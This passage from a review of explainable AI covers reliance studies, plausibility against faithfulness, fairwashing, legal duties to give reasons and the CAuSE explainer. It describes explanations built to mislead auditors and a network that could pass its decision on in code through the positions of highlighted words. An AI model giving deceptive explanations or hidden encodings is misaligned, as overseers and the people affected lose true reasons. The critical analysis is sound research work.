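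For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, which was better than either alone (complementary performance). Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. On all three tasks, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence.

For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. But with book reviews, people who saw explanations did 5% better when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to most people, who learned to rely on the model less.

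The LSAT explanations most resemble what a rationale generator produces. One of the researchers condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers to at most two sentences, and wrote an argument in the same tone and of similar length for every wrong option. People therefore saw a competent argument for whatever the model answered, much like the one an explainer trained on *x* and *y* would aim to provide. The argument gave no hint when the model had made a mistake, so the harm from wrong answers is easy to understand.

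The researchers also tried showing people an argument for the model's second choice whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

### Whether reasons help people answer questions

The participants in these studies could see the model's answer as well as the explanation. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested the reasons more directly. Online workers answered a question, read a reason generated by a language model, and answered again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority's answers. The questions came from StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several facts, and OBQA, which has multiple-choice science questions.

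| People's answers | Researchers' label | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Wrong after | Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Right before and after | Unsure | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The label "not useful" covers both people the reason misled and people who were wrong all along. Everyone saw a reason before the second attempt, so some of the "useful" cases may be due to thinking about the question twice rather than to the reason.

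The examples show that a reason can help without being true. Asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, the model wrote that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The first date is wrong by more than two centuries, but people who read the reason changed their answer to "yes", which is correct. The model gave a misleading reason when asked whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. It wrote that the two had recorded together and that Atkins was known as a good friend, but the correct answer is "no".

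Easier measurements didn't predict which reasons would help. On StrategyQA, the association between usefulness and whether the model had answered correctly was 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the association with similarity to people's own reasons was 0.041. The most accurate model answered 67% of the questions correctly, but 44% of its reasons were labelled "not useful", the highest share of any model tested. GPT-3 answered only 60% correctly, but 26% of its reasons got that label.

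Useful reasons also helped people answer related questions. For example, someone who has read how much land the Moscow Kremlin and Disneyland occupy can work out which is bigger. Joshi and colleagues used this idea to train a model, giving it a higher reward when its reason helped another language model answer related questions. After training, the share of useful reasons rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share of "not useful" ones fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The model's own accuracy fell by about 2 points. The gain is small, and the reward doesn't measure whether the reason accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

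### Studies since 2025

The models that Joshi and colleagues used are now several generations old, but better writing has not eliminated overreliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. In the same study, links to sources increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

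People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or missing. Inconsistency is usually a defect, but here it served as a warning. Training a model to avoid contradictions without making its answers more accurate would remove that warning.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several styles of explanation with a prediction alone. People who saw explanations followed the model more often, but their accuracy hardly changed. Much of the increase in following the model came from cases where it was wrong. This last finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation, but it matches what Bansal and colleagues found with experts' arguments.

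*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. The gain was 2.1 points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and 3.8 points when it gave separate recommendations for different types of input. However, the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations help people tell the two apart. The same pattern would be expected if explanations simply made people more likely to agree with an AI that was usually right, as in the example of the 1,000 loan decisions.

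The clearest counterexample comes from LSAT questions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of support:

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Experts' explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
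| Language model's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so they did more than make people agree with it. The figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time. People who saw only its predictions did worse than they would have by copying them, while those who also read the language model's explanations did better. The reported statistics seem to imply only about 80 participants in total, but the difference is large.

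This study and Bansal's reached different results on the same kind of question, possibly because the arguments for wrong answers differed in quality. Bansal and colleagues deliberately made theirs as polished as the arguments for right answers, whereas a language model defending a wrong answer may make a logical slip that a careful reader can find.

People may also differ in whether they read an explanation to check an answer or to avoid checking it themselves. Sun ran a fact-checking experiment with 208 online workers, who saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, or only a number for its uncertainty. People who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence. This is only an association, and reliance was self-reported, but it suggests that the people who rely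 most on the AI, and so most need a warning, are the least likely to look at the evidence behind its explanation.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Overreliance may be a choice people make to save effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that a person can do the task, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Accepting takes no effort, but the answer is sometimes wrong. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, people gain little from it, and many will accept the answer unchecked.

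Five studies with 731 people in total tested whether an AI's explanations help people. In the basic task, people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The highlighted path didn't measurably reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, which took the most effort to solve alone, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

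The form of the explanation also mattered. Another version listed the same route as written steps, such as "left, up, right". People had to trace each step on the maze, and the written routes did not reduce overreliance at any difficulty level. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer, though a group this small can only show that overreliance isn't inevitable.

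The researchers then varied the reward, paying people either $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct maze. If the AI is wrong one time in five, checking every answer earns a person at most an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate, and 0.2 cents at the lower one. People overrelied on the AI less at the higher rate, as the theory predicts.

Fok and Weld argue similarly that explanations in general improve a decision only to the extent that they let the reader verify the answer. In their examples, a reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source, but can't confirm that a film review is positive from highlighted praise, because the next paragraph may say the film was terrible.

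One paper sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five results where they could, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Of the other 24 results, 21 did not show complementary performance. The remaining three did, but people performed just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence.

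The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. They classed the LSAT explanations in Bansal's study as not allowing verification, yet the 2026 LSAT study found that explanations helped people recover from errors. Perhaps the explanations in the 2026 study were easier to check. But the theory can account for almost any result unless there is a way to measure, before the experiment, how checkable an explanation is.

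Taken together, the two papers suggest that an explanation will reduce overreliance when:

- the task is hard to do unaided;
- checking the explanation takes much less effort than doing the task;
- a wrong answer leaves a fault in the explanation that the reader can recognise;
- a correct answer is worth the effort of checking.

An explanation may also allow only one kind of check. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the reader can tell that the route is wrong, but not that the maze has no other route. And if the question is which exit is nearest, the reader needs paths to all the exits to compare them.

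The bank's letters only partly meet these conditions. An officer can check "your income is below £20,000" against a payslip in a minute and catch a typing error. But the officer can't verify from any letter that an applicant will default, because that depends on future events. Fok and Weld give predicting reoffending as a similar case.

### Whether the explanations were true

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the reader check the answer. For example, a valid proof helps even if its author guessed the answer first. They limit this argument to people who make decisions with a model's advice, and accept that faithful explanations may help people find faults in a model or audit it.

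The experiments can't settle how much faithfulness matters, because hardly any of them established whether their explanations were faithful.

| Study | Explanations | What is known about their faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pafla and colleagues | Highlights and written reasons | Not tested; ChatGPT had no access to the model |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Attribution scores | Not measured, apart from deliberate placebos |
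| Bansal and colleagues | LIME highlights; experts' highlights and arguments | Not measured for LIME; experts did not describe the model's reasoning |
| Joshi and colleagues | Reasons from the model that answered | Not tested |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Paths through mazes | The AI was simulated, so it had no reasoning to describe |

Bansal and colleagues chose their combination of model and LIME partly for the plausibility of its explanations, which human judges ranked highest. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* likewise notes that a language model's explanation describes why the answer is correct, not necessarily why the model gave it.

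The nearest exception is an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which both Bansal's paper and Fok and Weld's cite. People estimated apartment prices with help from simple regression models, whose workings can be read directly. Their average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model, compared with $200,000 for the model alone. Fok and Weld report that such models have not improved people's decisions significantly more than post-hoc explanations have. Seeing a model's true workings was apparently not enough for people to know when to overrule it.

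The fraud study comes closest to comparing true and false explanations of the same decision, because it included placebo explanations that used random features. Analysts did about as well with these as with the computed explanations. But the computed explanations hadn't improved their decisions either, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a true and helpful explanation would do.

None of these experiments gave reasons to the people affected by a decision and then tracked whether they got it changed. Faithfulness could matter far more to them than to an officer checking a single answer, since they may spend months acting on the reason. Researchers could test this directly with the pair of bank models suggested earlier, which refuse the same applicants for different reasons. They would give half of each model's refused applicants the true reason and half the other model's reason, in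 equally convincing letters, and record who succeeded in a second application or an appeal.

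## Why truth and usefulness pull apart

*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) disputes what it describes as the common view among researchers, that an explanation has to give up some truth to suit its readers. An explanation may give up some truth for three reasons: the target model may decide on grounds that people would not give, readers can only take in so much, and an organisation may gain from explanations that persuade. These causes need different remedies, and not all of them set truth against usefulness.

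### When the model's reasons differ from people's

Suppose the bank reruns the target model on 100 refused applications, changing one fact at a time. Changing only the postcode would reverse 60 of the refusals, and changing only the debt ratio (debts as a share of income) would reverse the other 40. Officers would cite the debt ratio to explain all 100.

For this example, count a letter as true if it names the fact whose change would have reversed the refusal. An explainer that copies the officers perfectly writes 40 true letters and matches the officers in all 100 cases. One that always tells the truth writes 100 true letters and matches the officers in 40 cases. Other explainers fall somewhere in between. If an explainer names the postcode in a share *w* of the 60 disputed cases and the debt ratio everywhere else, then

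true letters = 40 + 60*w*

letters that match the officers = 100 − 60*w*

| Share of disputed cases explained truthfully (*w*) | True letters | Letters that match the officers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 94 | 46 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 |

The two counts always add up to 140, so each additional true letter means one fewer match. Training on more of the officers' letters doesn't help, because it only moves *w* closer to 0. The number of true letters at stake depends on how many cases are disputed. If the model and the officers disagreed in only 5 cases out of 100, an explainer that copied the officers would still write 95 true letters.

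However, an explanation that matches the officers' reasons doesn't help a refused applicant. If she acted on the officers' reason in any of the 60 disputed cases, she would pay off her debts for nothing. Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen object to post-hoc explanations on these grounds in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023). As Nicholson Price explains in a 2025 review for the online law journal Jotwell, people who don't get the actual reason for a decision can't know what to change.

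Few people can move house to get a loan, so the true letter may be little comfort to the applicant. But she would know that paying off her debts won't help, and she could complain about the use of postcodes or try another bank. The letters that help applicants are therefore the 40 + 60*w true ones. In this example, truth conflicts with plausibility but not with usefulness to the applicant. An auditor looking for unfair treatment would also want the true letters.

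People may not believe a strange reason. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, notes that people understand and trust models better when the models match their expectations. An applicant who thinks the postcode was given as the reason by clerical error may pay off her debts anyway. The bank could give her evidence, such as the model's decision on the same application with a different postcode.

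Officers' reasons are a doubtful standard even apart from this. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (2024) cites earlier work pointing out that people can write explanations for incorrect labels, and that their explanations of most tasks leave out part of the reasoning. An officer could probably write a sensible letter justifying a mistaken refusal.

### When the full truth is too long

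Readers' limited attention creates a conflict between truth and usefulness. In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) distinguish interpretability, or how well people can understand a description of a system, from completeness, or how accurately it describes the system's operation. A more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

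One can always explain a neural network completely by listing every weight and every operation. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of ResNet, an image-recognition network with about 50 million weights that performs about ten billion operations to classify one picture. Someone who read one operation per second would need more than 300 years to read them all.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale in a refusal letter. Suppose twelve features contributed equally to a refusal. A letter that names three of them covers a quarter of the score. The bank could choose those three in 220 different ways, and all 220 letters would be equally accurate. In the earlier example with six features, the three largest scores made up 78% of the total, so a short letter left out much less. How much a short letter leaves out depends on how evenly the features contribute to the score.

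A letter that names three of the twelve features is incomplete, but it is false only if it implies that nothing else mattered. The bank could add that these three account for about a quarter of the score and offer the full list on request. Gilpin and colleagues recommend something similar. They want systems to offer more detailed descriptions to people who need them, and researchers to judge an explanation method on its whole range, from the simplest description to the most complete. They consider it unethical to simplify a description in order to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations.

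Herman proposes first producing the most faithful description that a given form allows, then simplifying it for the reader. For example, a researcher might fit a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, that is 40 levels deep and then cut it to 10. A reason that could have involved 40 conditions now has at most 10, and the researcher can compare the two trees to measure how much faithfulness was lost. An explainer that writes a short letter straight from the application and the refusal never produces the full description, so the researcher has nothing to compare the letter with.

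Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, they conclude that post-hoc explanation cannot be both truthful and useful, because faithful explanations of a complex model are too complicated for most users to follow. They call this the "deep-superficial paradox".

That conclusion is too strong because it considers only the two ends of the scale, and an explanation in between could be worth having. For example, "A different postcode would have reversed this refusal" is short, true and useful to an applicant, although it leaves out nearly everything the model computed. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* also notes that there can still be a choice between explanations that are all highly truthful. A well-meaning developer can choose one that people will understand, but a less scrupulous developer can choose one that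 makes the model look good.

### When someone gains from persuasion

If all 220 letters are equally accurate, a bank that wants to avoid complaints can send the one that names the three most respectable features. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it is as faithful as its form allows, and persuasive if it gives up some faithfulness to suit the reader. Persuasive explanations in this sense include both honest simplifications and attempts to win trust.

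Herman worries mainly that researchers could drift towards persuasion without intending to. They test explanation methods on people, publish the ones that score well and then imitate them. If people prefer explanations that match their expectations, this process will select methods that are good at matching expectations. Herman argues this rather than measuring it, but there is some evidence that people's approval is a poor way to select explanations. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations, participants found 60% of the explanations for a model's incorrect predictions convincing.

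Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) ran the clearest test of deliberate persuasion in *How do I fool you?*. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, and asked 47 law students which of the 37 facts about each defendant a model should and should not use. The students' clear choices were to leave out race and gender and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

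The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students most wanted. The model was a readable list of rules, but the researchers treated it as a black box and generated three other rule lists to explain it. Each explanation agreed with at least 97% of the model's predictions. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

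| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation A | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation B | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation C | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little. But the gap between the versions that mention race and gender and those that don't is unlikely to be chance. The students' written reasons for their answers also mostly concerned race and gender. Trust here means an answer to a survey question, and none of the students had to deploy anything.

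Explanations B and C could agree with the model so often because other facts can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such an explanation can mislead even when the agreement is perfect. In their proof, two features always have the same value. The model uses the one people would object to and the explanation uses the one they would accept, so both give the same answer in every case that occurs. To tell them apart, someone has to invent a case in which the features differ, as the bank did when it changed only the postcode in the application.

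The students judged explanations that the researchers had designed to mislead them. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, studied how a company could produce such explanations systematically. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. In their scenario, a company fears an audit, so it looks for a simple set of rules that imitates its model but treats people more equally, and presents those rules as the explanation. Their software searches for rule lists that minimise

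(1 − *β*) × disagreement + *β* × unfairness + *λ* × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the rules and the model give different answers. Unfairness is the difference in how often two groups get the favourable answer. The company can raise *β* to make the rules look fairer, or raise *λ* to make them shorter.

One of their models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with an unfairness between men and women of 0.13. The software found rules that agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases but had an unfairness of only 0.058. It could also answer individual complaints. For each of 2,634 women who received the unfavourable prediction, it found rules that gave her the same prediction and showed no gap between men and women in similar circumstances.

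Rules that agree with a model in 90.8% of cases can still hide a lot of unfairness. Suppose half the people in a dataset are women. Giving a favourable answer to another 7.2% of the women would narrow the gap by as much as these rules did, but would change only 3.6% of all the answers. Fairwashing was harder on the other dataset, which concerned reoffending. The chosen rules halved the unfairness but agreed with the model in only 74.8% of cases, and an auditor would probably notice so much disagreement.

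*Fairwashing* provides evidence that the technique can work, but not that companies use it. The paper studies rule lists, which an auditor can run on new cases and compare with the model. Aïvodji and colleagues found that the rules tended to agree with the model slightly less often for people outside the group the rules were meant to satisfy, so new cases might expose the trick. Nobody can run a refusal letter on a new case, so a dishonest bank would have even more freedom with written reasons.

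Persuasion therefore sets the bank's interests against those of its readers. The remedy is to let somebody independent change the inputs and see what the model does, not to make the explainer better at writing. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of their students question the model through different explanations, including ones that showed how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted it, though six people are too few to establish how well this works.

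### Labelling rationales honestly

Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and their colleagues, who built the Frogger explainers, accept rationales as long as nobody presents them as the agent's actual reasoning. A developer who labels them honestly hasn't deceived anyone. Their best argument is that most people couldn't understand a literal account of the agent, such as the numbers in its table. A rationale is quick to read and fits what is happening on the screen.

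This seems reasonable for a game, where players lose little if they misunderstand why the frog jumped and can see for themselves whether the jump worked. The argument is weaker when people act on the reason. Suppose the bank's letter began, "This is the reason a loan officer might have given for refusing you." An applicant who understood that sentence would ask for the real reason. If she missed the distinction, she would start paying off her debts, even though they may not have caused the refusal.

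There is also some evidence that people pay little attention to labels. Lakkaraju and Bastani told all the law students in advance that the explanations were correlational, not causal, yet most of those who saw explanations B and C still trusted the model. The warning was technical, so a plainer one might work better. But these students were unusually well placed to notice a warning, because the researchers had recruited people who knew something about bail decisions.

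Ehsan and Riedl's studies measured which reasons people liked, so they don't settle the question of labelling. A study of labelling would have to check what people believed about the agent after reading both the label and the reason.

### Whether to train for plausibility

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* recommends against using plausibility either to evaluate explanations or to optimise them. It mainly argues that prediction and explanation are different kinds of task. A model learning to recognise tumours can treat doctors' labels as the correct answers, but an explanation has to describe how the model itself decides. Because people and machines decide differently, people's explanations are not the correct answers. The paper adds that plausibility isn't necessary for understanding, since people can understand an explanation without finding it reasonable.

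The 100 refusals support this argument. A bank that chose the explainer whose letters best matched the officers' would choose the one with *w* = 0, the least truthful in the table. The argument is weaker if the model and the officers nearly always agree, because the match is then an easy and fairly accurate guide to truth. But the bank can't know how often they agree until it has tested the model, and by then it has a better guide than the officers' letters.

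Training only for faithfulness would not be enough either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines systems in which one network highlights words in a text and a second network makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers usually accept the highlights as faithful because the second network received nothing else.

Yet the first network could make the decision itself and pass it on in code. For example, it might highlight more commas for one answer and more full stops for the other. The second network would then decode the answer without using the words' meanings. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system that judged film reviews, this network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random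 guessing. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the system used such a code, only that nothing prevented it.

They also describe a failure that training on people's highlights could cause. In their invented example, the review is "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." If the first network learned to highlight the words that people would pick, it could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" but highlight "disappointed", from which the second network would reach the same answer. The highlight would look sensible but conceal a prejudice, even in a system built to be faithful.

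Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is not enough, and that an explanation should also be true as readers will understand it. A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted assumes that the system decided because of that word. Developers have a legitimate reason to consider readers' expectations, because they have to know how people will interpret an explanation to make sure that interpretation is true.

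### Choosing a model that people can read

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cynthia Rudin urged researchers to stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high and to use models that people can read, which would avoid the problem. Afroogh and colleagues argue along similar lines that no readable explanation matches everything a complex model computes, so each one is wrong somewhere, and users don't know where.

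The argument counts against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, such as the rule lists in the bail experiment, but a statement about a single decision can still be true. For example, the bank can run the model once with a different postcode to check whether that would have reversed a refusal.

The bail experiment only partly supports Rudin's position. Of the students who read the model's own rules, 9.1% trusted it, compared with 10% of those who saw explanation A. An explanation that mentioned race and gender could therefore reveal the problem about as well as the model itself. The advantage of a readable model is that people don't have to wonder which kind of explanation they have received.

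Afroogh and colleagues also cite a study in which explanations didn't help 457 clinicians recognise that an AI system was biased. That is evidence against those explanations, but it doesn't show that a readable model would have done better. In the apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people could read the models directly and still didn't know when to overrule them.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Lakkaraju and Bastani write that complex models typically perform better, which makes them preferable in many situations. The bank can test this by training both kinds of model on its own records and comparing their errors. If the readable model is about as accurate, the bank has little reason to use the complex one and train an explainer for it. If the readable model is much less accurate, the bank will refuse more people who would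 have repaid, and giving them a clear reason does little to make up for the mistake.

For complex models, Afroogh and colleagues would instead have experts test the outputs and certify the system, without claiming to explain it to its users. They compare this to the painkiller acetaminophen, which doctors have used safely for decades although scientists do not fully understand how it works. Certification could show that the bank's model is accurate overall, but a refused applicant would still not know what she could change or whether the bank had treated her unfairly.

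### Evidence that the goals can agree

Two studies suggest that truth and plausibility may not conflict much in practice. Lu and Ma compared six methods for scoring how important each word in a text is to a model. The models judged film reviews, identified the purpose of short commands and sorted messages by topic. GPT-4 ranked the same words by how much a person would expect them to matter. Lu and Ma counted a method as plausible if its ranking agreed with GPT-4's, and as faithful if replacing the words it ranked highest changed the model's predictions.

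SHAP and LIME did best on faithfulness, and the four words they ranked most important overlapped with GPT-4's by more than 60% on the film reviews and the commands. Lu and Ma conclude that developers could optimise explanations for both goals.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The texts averaged only seven to nine words, so picking four words at random would give an overlap of about 45% to 54%. Agreement on the full rankings was weak. The standard of plausibility was also another model's output, which Lu and Ma had checked against only one researcher's rankings.

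A more persuasive result from the same study is that GPT-4's rankings were themselves fairly faithful. When the researchers replaced the words that GPT-4 had ranked highest in the topic messages, the models' confidence fell about as much as it did with LIME's choices, and more than with any of the four methods based on attention or gradients. GPT-4 had no access to the models' internal workings, so its knowledge of which words ought to matter was enough to produce these rankings. This is to be expected in tasks where models and people rely on the same words, such as "enjoy" in a film review. Such tasks correspond to a set of 100 refusals in which few cases are disputed. The result is little evidence about a loan model that relies on postcodes, and the study compared word rankings, not written reasons.

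Yeo and colleagues studied written reasons from six versions of Google's Gemma 2. The versions with more plausible explanations also tended to score higher on faithfulness, which the researchers measured with activation patching. GPT-4o judged plausibility, using human explanations as a reference. The researchers urge caution because the sample was small.

Even a strong correlation of this kind would not show that the goals agree, because it is measured across different models. Suppose two banks each use an explainer whose explanations are true in half the disputed cases. Customers dispute 10 out of every 100 refusals at the first bank and 60 out of every 100 at the second.

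| | Disputed cases | True letters | Letters that match the officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 10 | 95 | 95 |
| Second bank | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Truth and plausibility rise together across the two banks, even though each additional true letter within either bank means one fewer match. The same could be true of the Gemma models. A larger model may reason more like people do, which would make its explanations both more faithful and more plausible, but its developers could still make them less faithful by training it to sound convincing. To test for a conflict, researchers have to keep the target model fixed and change only how they train the explainer.

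### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit can't legally give the applicant plausible reasons in place of the true ones. It must send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or explains how to request them. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones. A lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the required score.

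The official commentary on the rule requires the reasons to be true, in that they must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The same would apply to a postcode. In the example of the 100 refusals, a bank that sent the officers' reasons would give the wrong principal reason 60 times.

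The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. They also have some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. For instance, they may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. These methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and either set of reasons can comply.

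The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues warned in 2019 that companies could exploit the lack of precise rules on what counts as a valid explanation. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in case C-203/22. In that case, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

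The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is what the bank tested when it changed the postcode. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

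This right is in force, but it mainly covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further, covering decisions that people make based on a high-risk AI system's output, if the decision significantly affects someone. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness. The person affected can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

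Applicants may not yet be able to rely on Article 86. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of its provisions to apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date for uses such as credit assessment is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains those duties, but it applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, so its starting date is debatable.

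Its wording also leaves a gap when an explainer is involved. If a model refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode but the explainer's letter cited her debts, a loan officer who relied on the refusal and read the letter might sincerely tell her that her debts were the main element of the decision. A court would then have to decide whether the officer's sincere account was a meaningful explanation.

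## Training the explainer to follow the model's behaviour

A loan officer can pass on the true reason for a refusal only if the explainer's letter contains it, and training the explainer on other officers' letters doesn't ensure this. To bring the target model into the training, researchers have either penalised the explainer when it behaves differently from the target model or trained it on the results of experiments on the target model.

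### Four losses

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach. Its target models are classifiers that assign a label to a picture and some accompanying text. The three tasks were answering the questions about images in VQA-X, deciding whether a meme is offensive, and labelling pairs from e-SNLI-VE, a version of e-SNLI that replaces the first sentence with a picture. The researchers kept the classifiers frozen, meaning that training the explainer did not change their weights.

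Each classifier has an encoder, which turns the picture and text into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a small final network, which turns the hidden state into a probability for each label. The explainer is built around GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. An adapter converts the hidden state into the form in which GPT-2 normally receives a word. GPT-2 then writes a label followed by a reason, as in "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes".

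Two more parts are needed during training. As GPT-2 writes, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score at each position. An aggregator adds up these scores over all the positions and converts the totals into a list of the same length as the hidden state. A copy of the classifier's final network then predicts a label from that list. The training loss is the sum of four terms:

1. **Imitation of people's reasons.** This is the usual word-by-word loss.
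2. **Agreement with the classifier's output.** If the classifier gives label *k* the probability *P*(*k*) and the copy gives it *Q*(*k*), the term is Σₖ *P*(*k*) (log *P*(*k*) − log *Q*(*k*)). In the researchers' toy example, the classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.10, 0.82 and 0.08, and the copy gives them 0.20, 0.65 and 0.15. With natural logarithms, the term is then 0.07.
3. **Agreement after a swap.** The software runs the classifier's final network on two inputs. During the second run, it overwrites a random 20% of the network's internal values with those from the first run. It makes the same swap in the copy and compares the two outputs with the same formula.
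4. **Similarity of weights.** This term grows with the differences between the weights of the final network and those of the copy.

Training includes the swap because two networks can give the same labels on ordinary inputs while working differently. Suppose the bank's model has one internal value for an applicant's debts and another for her postcode. Moving the postcode value from one applicant's run into another's creates a combination that neither application contained. If the model's decision changes and the copy's doesn't, the two use the value differently, and the third term rises.

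People had already written reasons for VQA-X and e-SNLI-VE. The memes had none, so GPT-4o wrote reasons for the offensive memes, and evaluators edited about half of the reasons in the test set by hand.

When the classifier chose the wrong label, the researchers could not use the person's reason because it argued for a different label. In these cases, they trained the explainer to give only the classifier's label. They therefore never trained the explainer on reasons for mistakes, which are the decisions an auditor would most want explained.

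### How well the explainer follows the classifier

The insertion test adds a word to the input, but there is no obvious equivalent for a picture, so Bandyopadhyay and colleagues altered the hidden state instead. They call their measure CCMR (counterfactual consistency via multimodal representation). For each test case, they find the most similar case that the classifier labels differently. They adjust the first case's hidden state until the classifier's final network switches to the second case's label, then give the adjusted state to the explainer and check whether it switches too.

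The explainer's text for an altered state sometimes names no label. The composite score is therefore 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the agreement on labels and *b* is the share of texts that name a label. The score is low if either *a* or *b* is low.

These results are for a VisualBERT classifier on the VQA-X task. Both explainers received the hidden state and differed only in their training loss. BLEU-4 counts shared sequences of up to four words.

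| | People's reasons only | All four terms |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the classifier, ordinary inputs | 87.50 | 87.83 |
| Agreement, altered hidden states | 6.17 | 26.84 |
| Texts that name a label, altered hidden states | 70.93% | 80.19% |
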